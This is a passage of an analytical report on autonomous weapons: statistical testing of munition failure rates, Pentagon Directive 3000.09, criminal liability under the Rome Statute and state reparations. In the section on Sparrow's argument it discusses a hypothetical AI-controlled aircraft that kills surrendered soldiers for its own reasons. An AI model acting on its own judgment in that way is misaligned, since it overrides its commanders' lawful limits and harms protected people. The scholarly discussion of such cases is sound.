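This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A munition with a higher failure rate would pass that test less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that a munition that passes has a 95% chance of being that safe.

The table applies the bound to the road where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military and the munitions hit 19 of those.

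| Clean trials with civilian vehicles | Upper bound on the rate of wrong attacks | Share of strikes that would be wrong at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 34% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 1% |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the army would then need some 4,700 trials to show the same rate of 1 in 1,000. Even a munition that errs once in 10,000 encounters, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. Manufacturers will therefore want to repeat failed tests, and reviewers should insist on seeing every attempt. A munition that errs once in 1,000 encounters has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, but if its maker can run the whole test ten times, the chance of at least one failure-free run rises to 40%.

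The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers fly the munition 100 times past each of 30 vehicle models, they have 3,000 results. But if the software responds to a given model the same way every time, they have in effect tested it only 30 times. Even if they picked the models at random, they have shown only that it mistakes fewer than about 10% of models for targets.

The assumption that test conditions resemble those of use fails in war. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in smoke. Even with no failures in those 30 trials, the munition's failure rate in smoke could be almost 10%. If half of its encounters in battle happen in smoke, its overall failure rate could be nearly 5%, about fifty times the figure the tests seemed to establish. Testers could run more trials in smoke, but an enemy who discovers a different weakness will create the conditions that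 expose it. The failure rate then depends partly on the enemy's choices, so past trials cannot set an upper limit on it.

Simulations can supply thousands of trials cheaply, but a run without a failure shows only how the weapon behaves in the simulator. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the expert group, warns that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. This goes too far, since a simulated street can also reveal a fault in a complex system. But the warning is a good reason not to treat thousands of simulated runs without a failure as evidence of a low failure rate on real streets.

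An army that updated the munition every month and repeated the full test each time would need about 100 trials a day. Engineers can fly fewer trials by replaying old sensor recordings to the new software. But once they have used those recordings to correct the software's mistakes, success on the same recordings is much weaker evidence that it works, so they need to set some aside only for testing. An army can also reduce the testing needed by using the weapon only in conditions it has tested and programming it to hold fire elsewhere.

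### Directive 3000.09

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires two rounds of approval by senior officials for most autonomous weapons.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
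| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations cover the controls, training and doctrine |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | Completed tests, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The weapon must also keep to the time and area its users intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Before fielding, the officials check that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. A previously approved weapon must go through both rounds again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially enough to fall outside the approval. Smaller changes still require testing, including changes in a system's operating state through machine learning (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This rule is better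 than one that covers only new hardware, although officials still have to judge what "substantially" means.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles. Another covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. An operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of tank does not count as a group. The munition over the road searches for any vehicle that fits its profile, so it would need the senior review. A version that could only pursue a column the operator had already picked would be exempt.

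The Pentagon directive's main standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a defence official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person approves each strike. The directive does not require this, and it defines autonomous weapons as ones that do not need such approval. Officials could decide that the judgment of the officer who launches the munition is enough.

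The directive also leaves its standard for errors open. Designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but without a figure, it is unclear whether the army needs 300 trials without an error or 15,000. The directive rightly requires tests against enemies who adapt, though no test can include every trick an enemy will invent.

Michael Horowitz, the automation-bias researcher who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters in 2023 that it also does not ban any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover early science and technology work. Article 36, by contrast, applies from the moment a state begins to study a weapon, when engineers can still change the design cheaply.

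The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate legal review is still required. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an enacted law reproduced by AGORA, requires the defense secretary to tell congressional committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it is expected to last. Members of Congress may therefore learn of a waiver only after the military has used the weapon. The law also adds legal reviews to the Pentagon's reports to Congress on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

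### Changes to American policy in 2026

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) stated that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That claim looks premature, because Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, still described the requirement as part of the directive that summer. The memo did order a new policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the Pentagon would reconsider earlier limits.

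On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and then to review it every year. On 24 July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and no revised text appears to have been published since. Annual reviews make sense for software that changes so quickly, but they also give each administration a yearly chance to loosen the standard.

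The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June that would write the review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop it by reissuing the directive. According to Liang, the bill would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon to collect data on failures and near misses. Those records would help reviewers check whether a weapon's failure rate in the field matches its test results. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. The Senate bill would make the office that oversees operational testing responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, which could leave too few testers to apply the stricter rules effectively.

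### Testing whether a language model can apply the law

Reviewers may eventually have to assess weapons that use general-purpose AI models. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called today's models "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. But Claude already helps users of Maven find points of interest, so how well it applies the law could matter even when people make the final decision.

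Examiners could write pairs of scenarios that differ in one legally decisive fact, such as whether the soldiers have left the bus, and give credit only when the model gets both right. A model that approved every strike would get half the individual scenarios right but none of the pairs. An exam on the text of the Geneva Conventions would be a poor test, because a model could recite the rule on surrender and still miss a surrender described in a scout's report. Examiners would need to leave out borderline questions of proportionality, where competent lawyers disagree, or use them only to check whether the model's answers are consistent. They would also have to test the model with incomplete and outdated information. A model that applied the law perfectly to the target record for Minab could still have approved the strike on the school, because the record listed the site as a military facility.

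## Criminal liability for intended and unintended harm

Reviews and tests can reduce the number of wrong strikes but cannot prevent them all. When a strike kills civilians, a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed a crime, which depends mostly on what that person intended and knew.

Suppose a munition over the road dives into a bus and kills 30 evacuees. The strike may have been deliberate, if the commander wanted to kill civilians and set the target profile to match buses. It may have been a known risk, if the commander wanted to destroy troop carriers, had read that about one strike in 100 would hit a civilian vehicle, and sent 100 munitions anyway. Or it may have resulted from an unforeseen fault, if the munition had done well in thorough tests but its software misclassified the luggage on the bus's roof as a gun mount.

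### What the Rome Statute requires

The Rome Statute is the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined it. Two of its war crimes could apply to the bus case. The crime of attacking civilians is intentionally directing an attack at people who take no direct part in the fighting, and a parallel crime covers intentional attacks on civilian objects. The crime of excessive incidental harm is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage expected. This crime applies only in wars between states.

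The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also makes unlawful attacks a war crime, but only if they kill or seriously injure someone. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Rome Statute has no such condition for attacks on civilians. An ICC prosecutor therefore does not need to prove that the commander's act caused the deaths, which could be difficult if nobody can reconstruct why the software targeted the bus.

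Article 30 of the statute sets the general mental requirement of "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge of a consequence requires the same awareness. The word "will" excludes consequences that a person only thinks might happen.

Recklessness and negligence generally do not meet the mental requirement in Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC). A reckless commander sees an unjustifiable risk of killing civilians and takes it, while a negligent one fails to see a risk that a careful commander would have seen. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC confirmed a strict reading of Article 30 in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. That reading excludes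 both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept that covers people who foresee a possible harm and accept it. Scholars still argue over whether *dolus eventualis* could be enough for unlawful attacks, because the statute defines those crimes with a separate term, "intentionally".

The protocol is broader. It requires an attack to be "wilful", which the ICRC's commentary and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpret as including recklessness but not negligence. Some states' national laws also punish certain negligent war crimes. A commander's guilt could therefore depend on which court hears the case.

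| Version of the strike | Attacking civilians (Rome Statute) | Excessive incidental harm (Rome Statute) | A court that accepts recklessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Guilty | Not needed, as there was no military target | Guilty |
| Known risk | Doubtful, even if a wrong strike was virtually certain | Guilty only if the commander knew the harm would be clearly excessive | Guilty if the risk was unjustifiable |
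| Unforeseen fault | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

### Proving a deliberate strike

A commander who deliberately attacks civilian buses commits a crime, whatever the weapon. Using an autonomous munition is no defence, because the commander chose buses as the target and the software only found one. The commander would be guilty under the Rome Statute even if the munition missed.

A commander's intent to attack civilians would be hard to prove. The commander could have chosen a target profile that fits both buses and troop carriers, such as a long hull with a hot engine at the back, and could claim to have been targeting troop carriers. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) adds that the operator and the programmer both give the weapon something like orders, so each could blame the other.

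Prosecutors may be able to use the target profile stored in the weapon and messages showing what the commander knew about traffic on the road. Bo and colleagues suggest that using a weapon outside the conditions its legal review approved could help prove intent or knowledge. Courts have also inferred intent from the choice of weapon. Croat forces shelled Stari Vitez, a Muslim quarter in central Bosnia, with "baby-bombs", home-made mortars that are hard to aim. A judgment in the Case Matrix Network's digest treats the use of these "blind" weapons as evidence that the attackers wanted to hit Muslim civilians. A court might draw the same inference about a commander who sent a munition that could not distinguish buses from troop carriers over a road full of buses.

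### Whether a 63% chance counts as knowledge

The known-risk strike is harder to judge. On the road where half of the vehicles are military, about 1% of strikes go wrong. If each of the 100 strikes has an independent 1% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one wrong strike is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

It rises with the number of strikes.

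| Strikes, each with a 1% chance of being wrong | Chance of at least one wrong strike |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

If one strike in 100 goes wrong on average, a commander who orders 100 strikes has a better than one-in-three chance that none will. Such a commander is hardly aware that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events. Bo and colleagues write that the user must either want the result or be "practically" or "virtually" certain of it. A court might find virtual certainty at 500 strikes, although the statute gives no figure.

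The answer also depends on what the court counts as one attack. If it judges each strike separately, the commander knew only of a 1% risk each time. If it judges the whole campaign, a wrong strike is virtually certain once the campaign is long enough. If ten officers each order 50 strikes, each has a 39% chance of ordering a wrong one, although at least one wrong strike among the 500 is almost certain. An army should not be able to avoid liability by dividing up the work. But it would also be odd to convict a commander merely for fighting a long war, since any army that drops 500 bombs knows that some will probably miss their targets.

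The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but copies of the same software often share their errors. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that every copy of the software mistakes a common type of bus for a troop carrier, and all 100 munitions encounter such buses. The chance of at least one wrong strike is then only 1%, but if the error occurs, all 100 strikes will be wrong. The commander is therefore least likely to meet the requirements of Article 30 when a single fault could do the most damage.

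Even if the commander is virtually certain that civilians will be hit, the known-risk strike may not amount to the crime of attacking civilians. A pilot who bombs an arms factory may be certain that a cleaner inside will die, but that death is legally incidental, and the test is whether it was excessive. If foresight alone were enough, every foreseen civilian death would amount to an attack on civilians, and the separate crime of excessive incidental harm would have no purpose. Bo and colleagues nevertheless think that virtual certainty "that the attack will be directed against civilians" is enough. The bus case differs from the factory case because the munition homes in on the bus itself. But the commander directed the munition at troop carriers, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

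The crime of excessive incidental harm fits the case better, at least if the court treats the whole operation as one attack. On the road where half the traffic is military, 100 strikes would destroy about 99 military vehicles and one civilian vehicle. A judge would probably not call that clearly excessive unless the commander knew that the civilian vehicle was likely to be a full bus. On the road where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the munitions would hit 19 military vehicles and about ten civilian ones, and the chance of hitting no civilian vehicle would be less than one in 10,000. A commander who knew those figures would know that civilians would die, and roughly how many. That knowledge would satisfy Article 30, and the main question at trial would be whether the military gain could justify the deaths.

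An attack like that is probably indiscriminate. Yet neither the Rome Statute nor the protocol has a separate crime for attacks that violate distinction by being indiscriminate, as Marta Bo explains in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). Judges have instead treated such attacks as attacks on civilians, including in the ICC's case against the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda. Bo doubts that this crime fits them well, because people who attack civilians aim at them, whereas those who attack indiscriminately usually do not care enough whom they hit.

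Bo argues in her 2021 article on the mental element, summarised by the Asser Institute (2021), that courts should accept some forms of risk-taking as intent. This would improve the law, because a judge could ask whether the risk was justified instead of how close to certain the deaths were. A court might then convict the commander on the civilian road but acquit the one on the half-military road, which roughly matches the distinction already in the laws of war. The change could also matter for decision-support systems. If planners dismissed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, as CNN's sources said, they may have been reckless, but Article 30 as the ICC reads it would not cover them.

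Bo concedes that even the wider standard would often fail, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. People who work with a machine may not notice the risk, either because of automation bias or because they cannot see how the machine reaches its results.

### When nobody foresaw the fault

If no one foresaw the fault, no one is guilty of a war crime under the Rome Statute or the protocol. A state that punishes negligence might still convict someone if careful testers would have found the fault, for example by flying the munition past a few loaded buses. The more thorough the actual tests were, the weaker the case for negligence.

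Bo and colleagues describe "normal accident" theory, which holds that complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other will inevitably have accidents, given enough time. A commander can therefore foresee that the munition will fail one day without being able to foresee a particular failure. Criminal law requires foresight of the particular failure. Otherwise, drivers would be guilty of a crime whenever they crashed, because they know they may crash eventually.

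Once someone reports that a munition has hit a bus with luggage on its roof, however, a commander who launches another over the same road is taking a known risk. Human Rights Watch asks whether one robot's unlawful act would put a commander on notice only about that robot or about every robot with the same programming. It should put the commander on notice about all of them, because they share the same faults. But this rule gives commanders who fear prosecution a reason not to read the reports. Lawmakers can remove that incentive only by also punishing commanders who fail to find out.

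### Operators who do not press the button

An operator who sees that the target is a bus full of civilians and approves the strike has directed an attack at civilians. The law is less clear when the munition will strike unless the operator aborts, and the operator watches the bus on the screen and does nothing.

Bo's 2022 article considers a weapon programmed to attack tanks that attacks a bus instead. She points out that Additional Protocol I and the Rome Statute describe unlawful attacks as acts, such as "directing" or "launching" them. Most national criminal laws accept that people can commit a crime by failing to act when they have a duty to do so, and the protocol obliges states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute removed a general provision on omissions because delegates could not agree on it, and scholars disagree about what its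 removal implies. Bo thinks the duty to suspend an unlawful attack could be the duty needed to convict someone for failing to act. Breaking the duty to take precautions is not in itself a war crime under either treaty.

The operator must also have been able to act. Someone with two seconds to stop one of 40 diving munitions has no real chance of doing so, and convicting them would be unjust. An operator who approves a strike after 20 seconds without noticing that the target is a bus also lacks the necessary knowledge.

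These differences give lawmakers a reason to require approval for each strike, apart from any effect on accuracy. Approving a strike is an act that can be prosecuted, and there is usually a record of it. If the operator can only abort, prosecutors must first persuade the court that failing to abort can be a crime.

### Commanders and their subordinates

Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Suppose a lieutenant sets an autonomous weapon's target profile to match buses, and the colonel in command ignores clear signs that this has happened. The colonel can be liable even without wanting any of the passengers to die.

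The doctrine assumes a human subordinate who commits a crime. The munition cannot commit one, because it has no intentions. If the lieutenant launched it in good faith and an unforeseen fault led it to the bus, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent. Human Rights Watch lists three further obstacles: the colonel may not know what the weapon is about to do, may be unable to stop it if it acts too fast or loses its link, and cannot punish it afterwards.

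Some lawyers would treat the weapon as the subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility. Bo and colleagues observe that this conflicts with principles adopted in 2019 by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, under which accountability cannot pass to machines and nobody should anthropomorphise the technology. It would also be a strange use of the doctrine, which relies on discipline, because a commander cannot punish a weapon.

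Command responsibility can apply to autonomous weapons because people launch them, and a colonel remains liable for a lieutenant who uses one criminally. Human Rights Watch therefore goes too far in concluding that it "would never be available" for these weapons. That conclusion also relies on the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, under which commanders must already have received some alarming information. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard may require more of them. According to Bo and colleagues, some lawyers would consider commanders negligent for not installing an available software update they knew would make the weapon more accurate.

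But this lower standard applies only where a subordinate has committed a crime. A colonel therefore has a legal duty to find out whether a lieutenant is about to kill civilians, but no similar duty regarding a munition.

### Programmers and manufacturers

A programmer who secretly wrote software to make a weapon target civilian buses would have the same intent to kill civilians as a commander who deliberately used the weapon against them. The prosecutor would still have to link the programmer's work to an armed conflict, which could be difficult if the programmer finished it in peacetime, years before the war. The link is easier to prove for an engineer who sends updates during the fighting.

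A more likely case is a programmer who knows about a fault and keeps quiet. The Rome Statute punishes people who help others commit a crime, but only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Someone who hides the fault to protect a sale is acting for money rather than for that purpose. There also has to be a crime to assist, and there may not be one if the commander didn't know about the fault. Bo and colleagues add that many people work on an autonomous weapon, often in separate teams, so it may be hard to show who knew what.

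Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, treats causation as the central problem, because many things can happen between the writing of the code and the strike. She would hold programmers responsible for risks that they could understand and foresee and that it was their job to control. They might therefore be responsible for a badly designed recognition program, but not for a failed communications link or for training images that they could not have known were wrongly labelled.

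Bo compares autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was allegedly streaming television. Federal investigators found failings by both the driver and the company, but prosecutors charged the driver and dropped the investigation of Uber. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) describes a similar pattern in aviation, where pilots kept being blamed even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Military courts could easily blame the last operator who handled the munition in the same way.

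The ICC cannot try a company that manufactures autonomous weapons, because it can try only individuals. Some national systems allow criminal charges against companies. In others, prosecutors would need to show that a particular manager had the necessary intent or knowledge. If they could not, the company could at most be made to pay money.

### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that nobody could be blamed for some killings by autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so for its own reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft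 does it.

Sparrow rules out the programmer, who may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If the machine learns from experience, its choices may also no longer reflect the original program. He thinks blaming the programmer would then be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. He also rules out the commander. An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to hold an officer responsible for a machine's choices, which the officer did not control. He rules out the machine as well, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

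Sparrow adds the premise that in a just war, someone must be capable of being held responsible for each death. An army that ignores this, he argues, treats its enemies "like vermin". Holding the commander responsible anyway would be unjust, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow's case depends on the idea that something could be independent enough to relieve the commander of blame without being responsible itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that this idea is incoherent, but Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a good answer. Children make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, yet they are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

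But the example also reveals a weakness in his argument. Most people would put much of the blame for a child soldier's killings on the adult who armed the child, even if the adult did not choose the victims.

Sparrow's argument does not cover the munition over the road. He accepts that existing weapons remain comparable to artillery, and a program that matches hull lengths and engine heat has no reasons of its own. If the munition hits a bus and nobody is guilty, it is because nobody had the guilty mind that criminal law requires. Better law could make someone liable in some of these cases, but it could not make Sparrow's aircraft capable of being punished.

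*Mind the Gap* applies the concern to actual legal doctrines. Human Rights Watch accepts that an operator who used a weapon to kill civilians could be guilty, but expects most other people involved to escape liability. It argues that this would defeat two purposes of punishment, deterring future crimes and showing victims that the law condemns what happened to them, and therefore wants a ban. Its argument depends partly on its definition of autonomous weapons, which excludes any whose targets a human can effectively review and veto. Convicting anyone will naturally be hard if nobody can control the weapon. The paper is more persuasive about unsupervised weapons than about all weapons that select their own targets.

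### Three replies

One reply is that launching the weapon can itself be blameworthy. A drunk driver does not choose whom to run over, but is to blame for driving. Likewise, an officer who sends an unreliable munition over a busy road is to blame for sending it, whatever it hits. This largely answers the moral problem. If launching was unreasonable, the officer is responsible, and if it was reasonable, the death was the kind of accident that Sparrow accepts will happen in war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. But the reply does not solve the legal problem, because launching a weapon recklessly is not itself a crime at the ICC.

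Kevin Jon Heller replies that accidents in war already go unpunished. As Bo recounts his argument, a soldier who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions commits no crime, and neither does one who genuinely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. Autonomous weapons would make matters worse only if they produced a larger gap in criminal liability than human soldiers do.

Heller is right about the bus. If a tired gunner had mistaken it for a troop carrier, nobody would be guilty of a war crime either. But the gap can be measured by the number of wrong strikes that go unpunished or by their share of all wrong strikes. Suppose soldiers would wrongly hit ten civilian vehicles and courts could convict someone for two of those strikes. If autonomous weapons hit only five and courts could convict nobody, the number of unpunished strikes would fall from eight to five, but the share would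 rise from 80% to 100%. The number matters more to people on the road, but a higher share weakens deterrence, because commanders who never expect to face trial have less reason to be careful, and the number of wrong strikes may then rise.

Bo does not accept that the present gap is inevitable. She cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The analyst thinks the commander wanted a low casualty estimate, and the commander thinks the intelligence was sound. Bo expects AI to add more people and more steps to this chain. She also doubts that investigators can separate machine errors from human ones well enough to make Heller's comparison. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that autonomous weapons would leave more deaths unpunished. As of May 2025, Bo knew of no war crimes prosecution over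 an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

The most useful reply is that states can assign duties in advance. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to the legal scholar Neha Jain, who surveys existing doctrines about people who direct the acts of others. It would be simpler to have an officer sign to accept responsibility for everything the munition does, including punishment if it goes wrong. There would then always be someone to prosecute, but that officer might not be at fault, which is the injustice Sparrow describes.

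Punishing people for neglecting specific duties would be fairer. A national law could require the launching officer to know the weapon's error rate in the kind of traffic on the road, keep to the conditions approved in the legal review, and stop using the weapon after a reported wrong strike until someone has investigated. It could also require the programmer to report known faults, and the colonel to take the same care over munitions as over lieutenants. An officer who knowingly broke one of these rules would be guilty even if the weapon harmed no civilians. Prosecutors would not have to prove why the software selected a particular vehicle.

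These duties also have to match what people have the ability and authority to do. An operator should not have to verify targets faster than is possible. If the duties are many and narrow, everyone might complete their own checks without considering whether the launch makes sense. One named officer should therefore decide on the launch as a whole, with access to the test results and the authority to refuse.

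Bo cautions in an Asser Institute article that criminal law is a last resort, and that relying on it too heavily could hold back technology that might reduce civilian casualties. If everyone did their duty and the munition still hit the bus because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed, a conviction would be unjust. The families would still have a strong claim to an explanation and compensation from the state or the manufacturer.

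## State responsibility and compensation for victims

If the munition kills 30 evacuees because of a fault nobody foresaw, their families cannot expect anyone to go to prison. They can still ask the attacking state to explain, apologise and pay. A state can be responsible under international law even when no individual is guilty of a crime, but victims have few ways to collect compensation.

### Attribution and breach

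The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on state responsibility in articles it adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It then owes full reparation, which means restoring what it can, paying for what it cannot restore, and acknowledging the wrong.

When an army launches the weapon, the launch is easy to attribute to the state. Under Article 4, whatever a state's armed forces do counts as the state's own conduct, even if they exceed their orders. The launch is therefore an act of the state, whether a person or a program then selects the bus as the target. Nayak and colleagues conclude that autonomy does not change this. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, asks whether a state is responsible when an operator has too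 little control over the weapon, and thinks Article 4 arguably still applies where a human supervises.

A strike is harder to attribute to a state if a militia launched a munition that the state supplied. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, requires the state to have had "effective control" over the operation. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "overall control" of the group was enough. Zigane (2026) prefers the tribunal's test in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, because opaque algorithms make it very hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. But the ICJ rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, and the difficulty of proving that a state directed a violation also arises when it gives a militia rifles.

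Whether the state broke the law is the harder question in the bus case. If the commander chose buses as targets, the state broke the rule of distinction. It also broke the law if the commander sent the munitions over the road where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, because that attack was indiscriminate. In either case, the state would owe reparation even if the International Criminal Court acquitted the commander for lack of intent. But if the army tested the munition thoroughly and had no reason to expect the fault, the state may not have broken any rule.

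### Pacholska's villagers

Magdalena Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that this gap comes from the laws of war, not from artificial intelligence. She imagines a base guarded by a gun that can detect approaching people. Villagers fleeing an armed group come towards the base after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and do not heed the warnings. In one version, the commander asks sentries to look. They confirm that the group seems hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the gun fires without anyone checking.

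Pacholska thinks the state probably broke no rule in the first version, provided that the commander could not feasibly have done more to verify the target. In her view, an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the rule of distinction, whether it began with a sentry or a computer. She cites a commission that decided claims between Eritrea and Ethiopia. In 2005 it accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property, but found no sign that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also taken the official position that violating the rule requires intent.

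Other lawyers regard distinction as an objective rule, which a state breaks whenever its forces attack civilians, whatever they believed. They point out that the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires wilfulness in its definition of war crimes but not in its basic ban on attacking civilians. This is a good textual argument, and Pacholska admits that the case law for her own view is modest. The Eritrea–Ethiopia ruling supports her only in part, because the commission also counted indiscriminate attacks as unlawful, and an army can make those without intending to hit civilians. If the objective view is right, the families on the bus have a claim even though nobody could have foreseen the fault.

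In the second version, Pacholska finds a breach because the army could have checked the target but did not. The commander's decision to use the gun in that way makes the state responsible. She notes that even Human Rights Watch thought it would be relatively easy to establish a state's responsibility for fully autonomous weapons.

Pacholska writes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control that excuses what would otherwise be a breach. An overlooked design fault, by contrast, could mean that the state neglected its duty to review new weapons. The bus example is closer to a design fault, because software that mistakes luggage for a gun mount is applying what it learned in training, whereas a jammed fin stops a munition from working as designed. A state also cannot plead *force majeure* if it accepted the risk of the event.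 An army whose own tests showed a 1% rate of wrong strikes could hardly claim that the next one was beyond its control. Pacholska also warns against treating every failure of military AI as a technical error.

Boutin adds that a state can breach its obligations before any strike, by developing or buying a weapon without making sure that its forces can use it lawfully. The families could therefore claim another breach, but the evidence would be in test records that armies keep secret.

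For future weapons that could rewrite their own rules, Pacholska proposes treating the weapon as an agent of the state. The state would then be directly responsible for the weapon's acts, and nobody would need to blame a commander who had acted properly. She borrows the ICJ's definition of an agent as "any person through whom it acts", but a munition is not a person. Even if the weapon's act is the state's act, a court still has to decide whether it was a breach. That question is harder because a machine cannot make a mistake either honestly or dishonestly.

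### Four routes for a widow

Suppose the strike was unlawful, and a woman whose husband died on the bus wants compensation. Her own government could claim on her behalf, but may prefer not to quarrel with the attacker. This option is unavailable if her government launched the munition. If a government does want to sue, the ICJ can hear the case only if both states consent. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, counted 72 of the UN's 193 members that had accepted the court's jurisdiction in general. China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them.

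Other governments can act too, because states owe the basic duties of the laws of war to the whole international community. Zigane explains that any state may invoke the attacker's responsibility and respond lawfully, for example by suspending arms exports. She finds governments reluctant because of alliances and the arms trade. An export ban might prevent another strike, but it would not compensate the widow.

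A claim by a victim's state can win compensation for the family, as happened after USS Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988. Iran sued the United States at the ICJ. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction and never admitted fault, but it settled in 1996 for $61.8 million to the victims' families, or a little over $200,000 for each person killed.

The widow could instead sue the attacking state in her own country's courts, but state immunity usually bars one state's courts from judging another state's military acts. In 2012 the ICJ held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting Italians sue it over Nazi war crimes, and that the gravity of the crimes made no difference. Some courts still deny immunity, as Ukraine's Supreme Court did to Russia in 2022. But a judgment is worth little if the losing state will not pay and its property abroad is largely protected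 from seizure.

That leaves victims with the attacking state's own courts and whatever the state chooses to pay. Crootof reports that the United States paid about $32 million to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and the spring of 2007, roughly half of what it paid in compensation for one airliner. Such payments can reach families quickly and without a trial, but the army decides who receives them and how much, and it does not have to explain what happened.

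### Koohi v. United States

Relatives of some of the passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the United States for negligence. They also sued several companies that had helped build Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, for design defects. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims.

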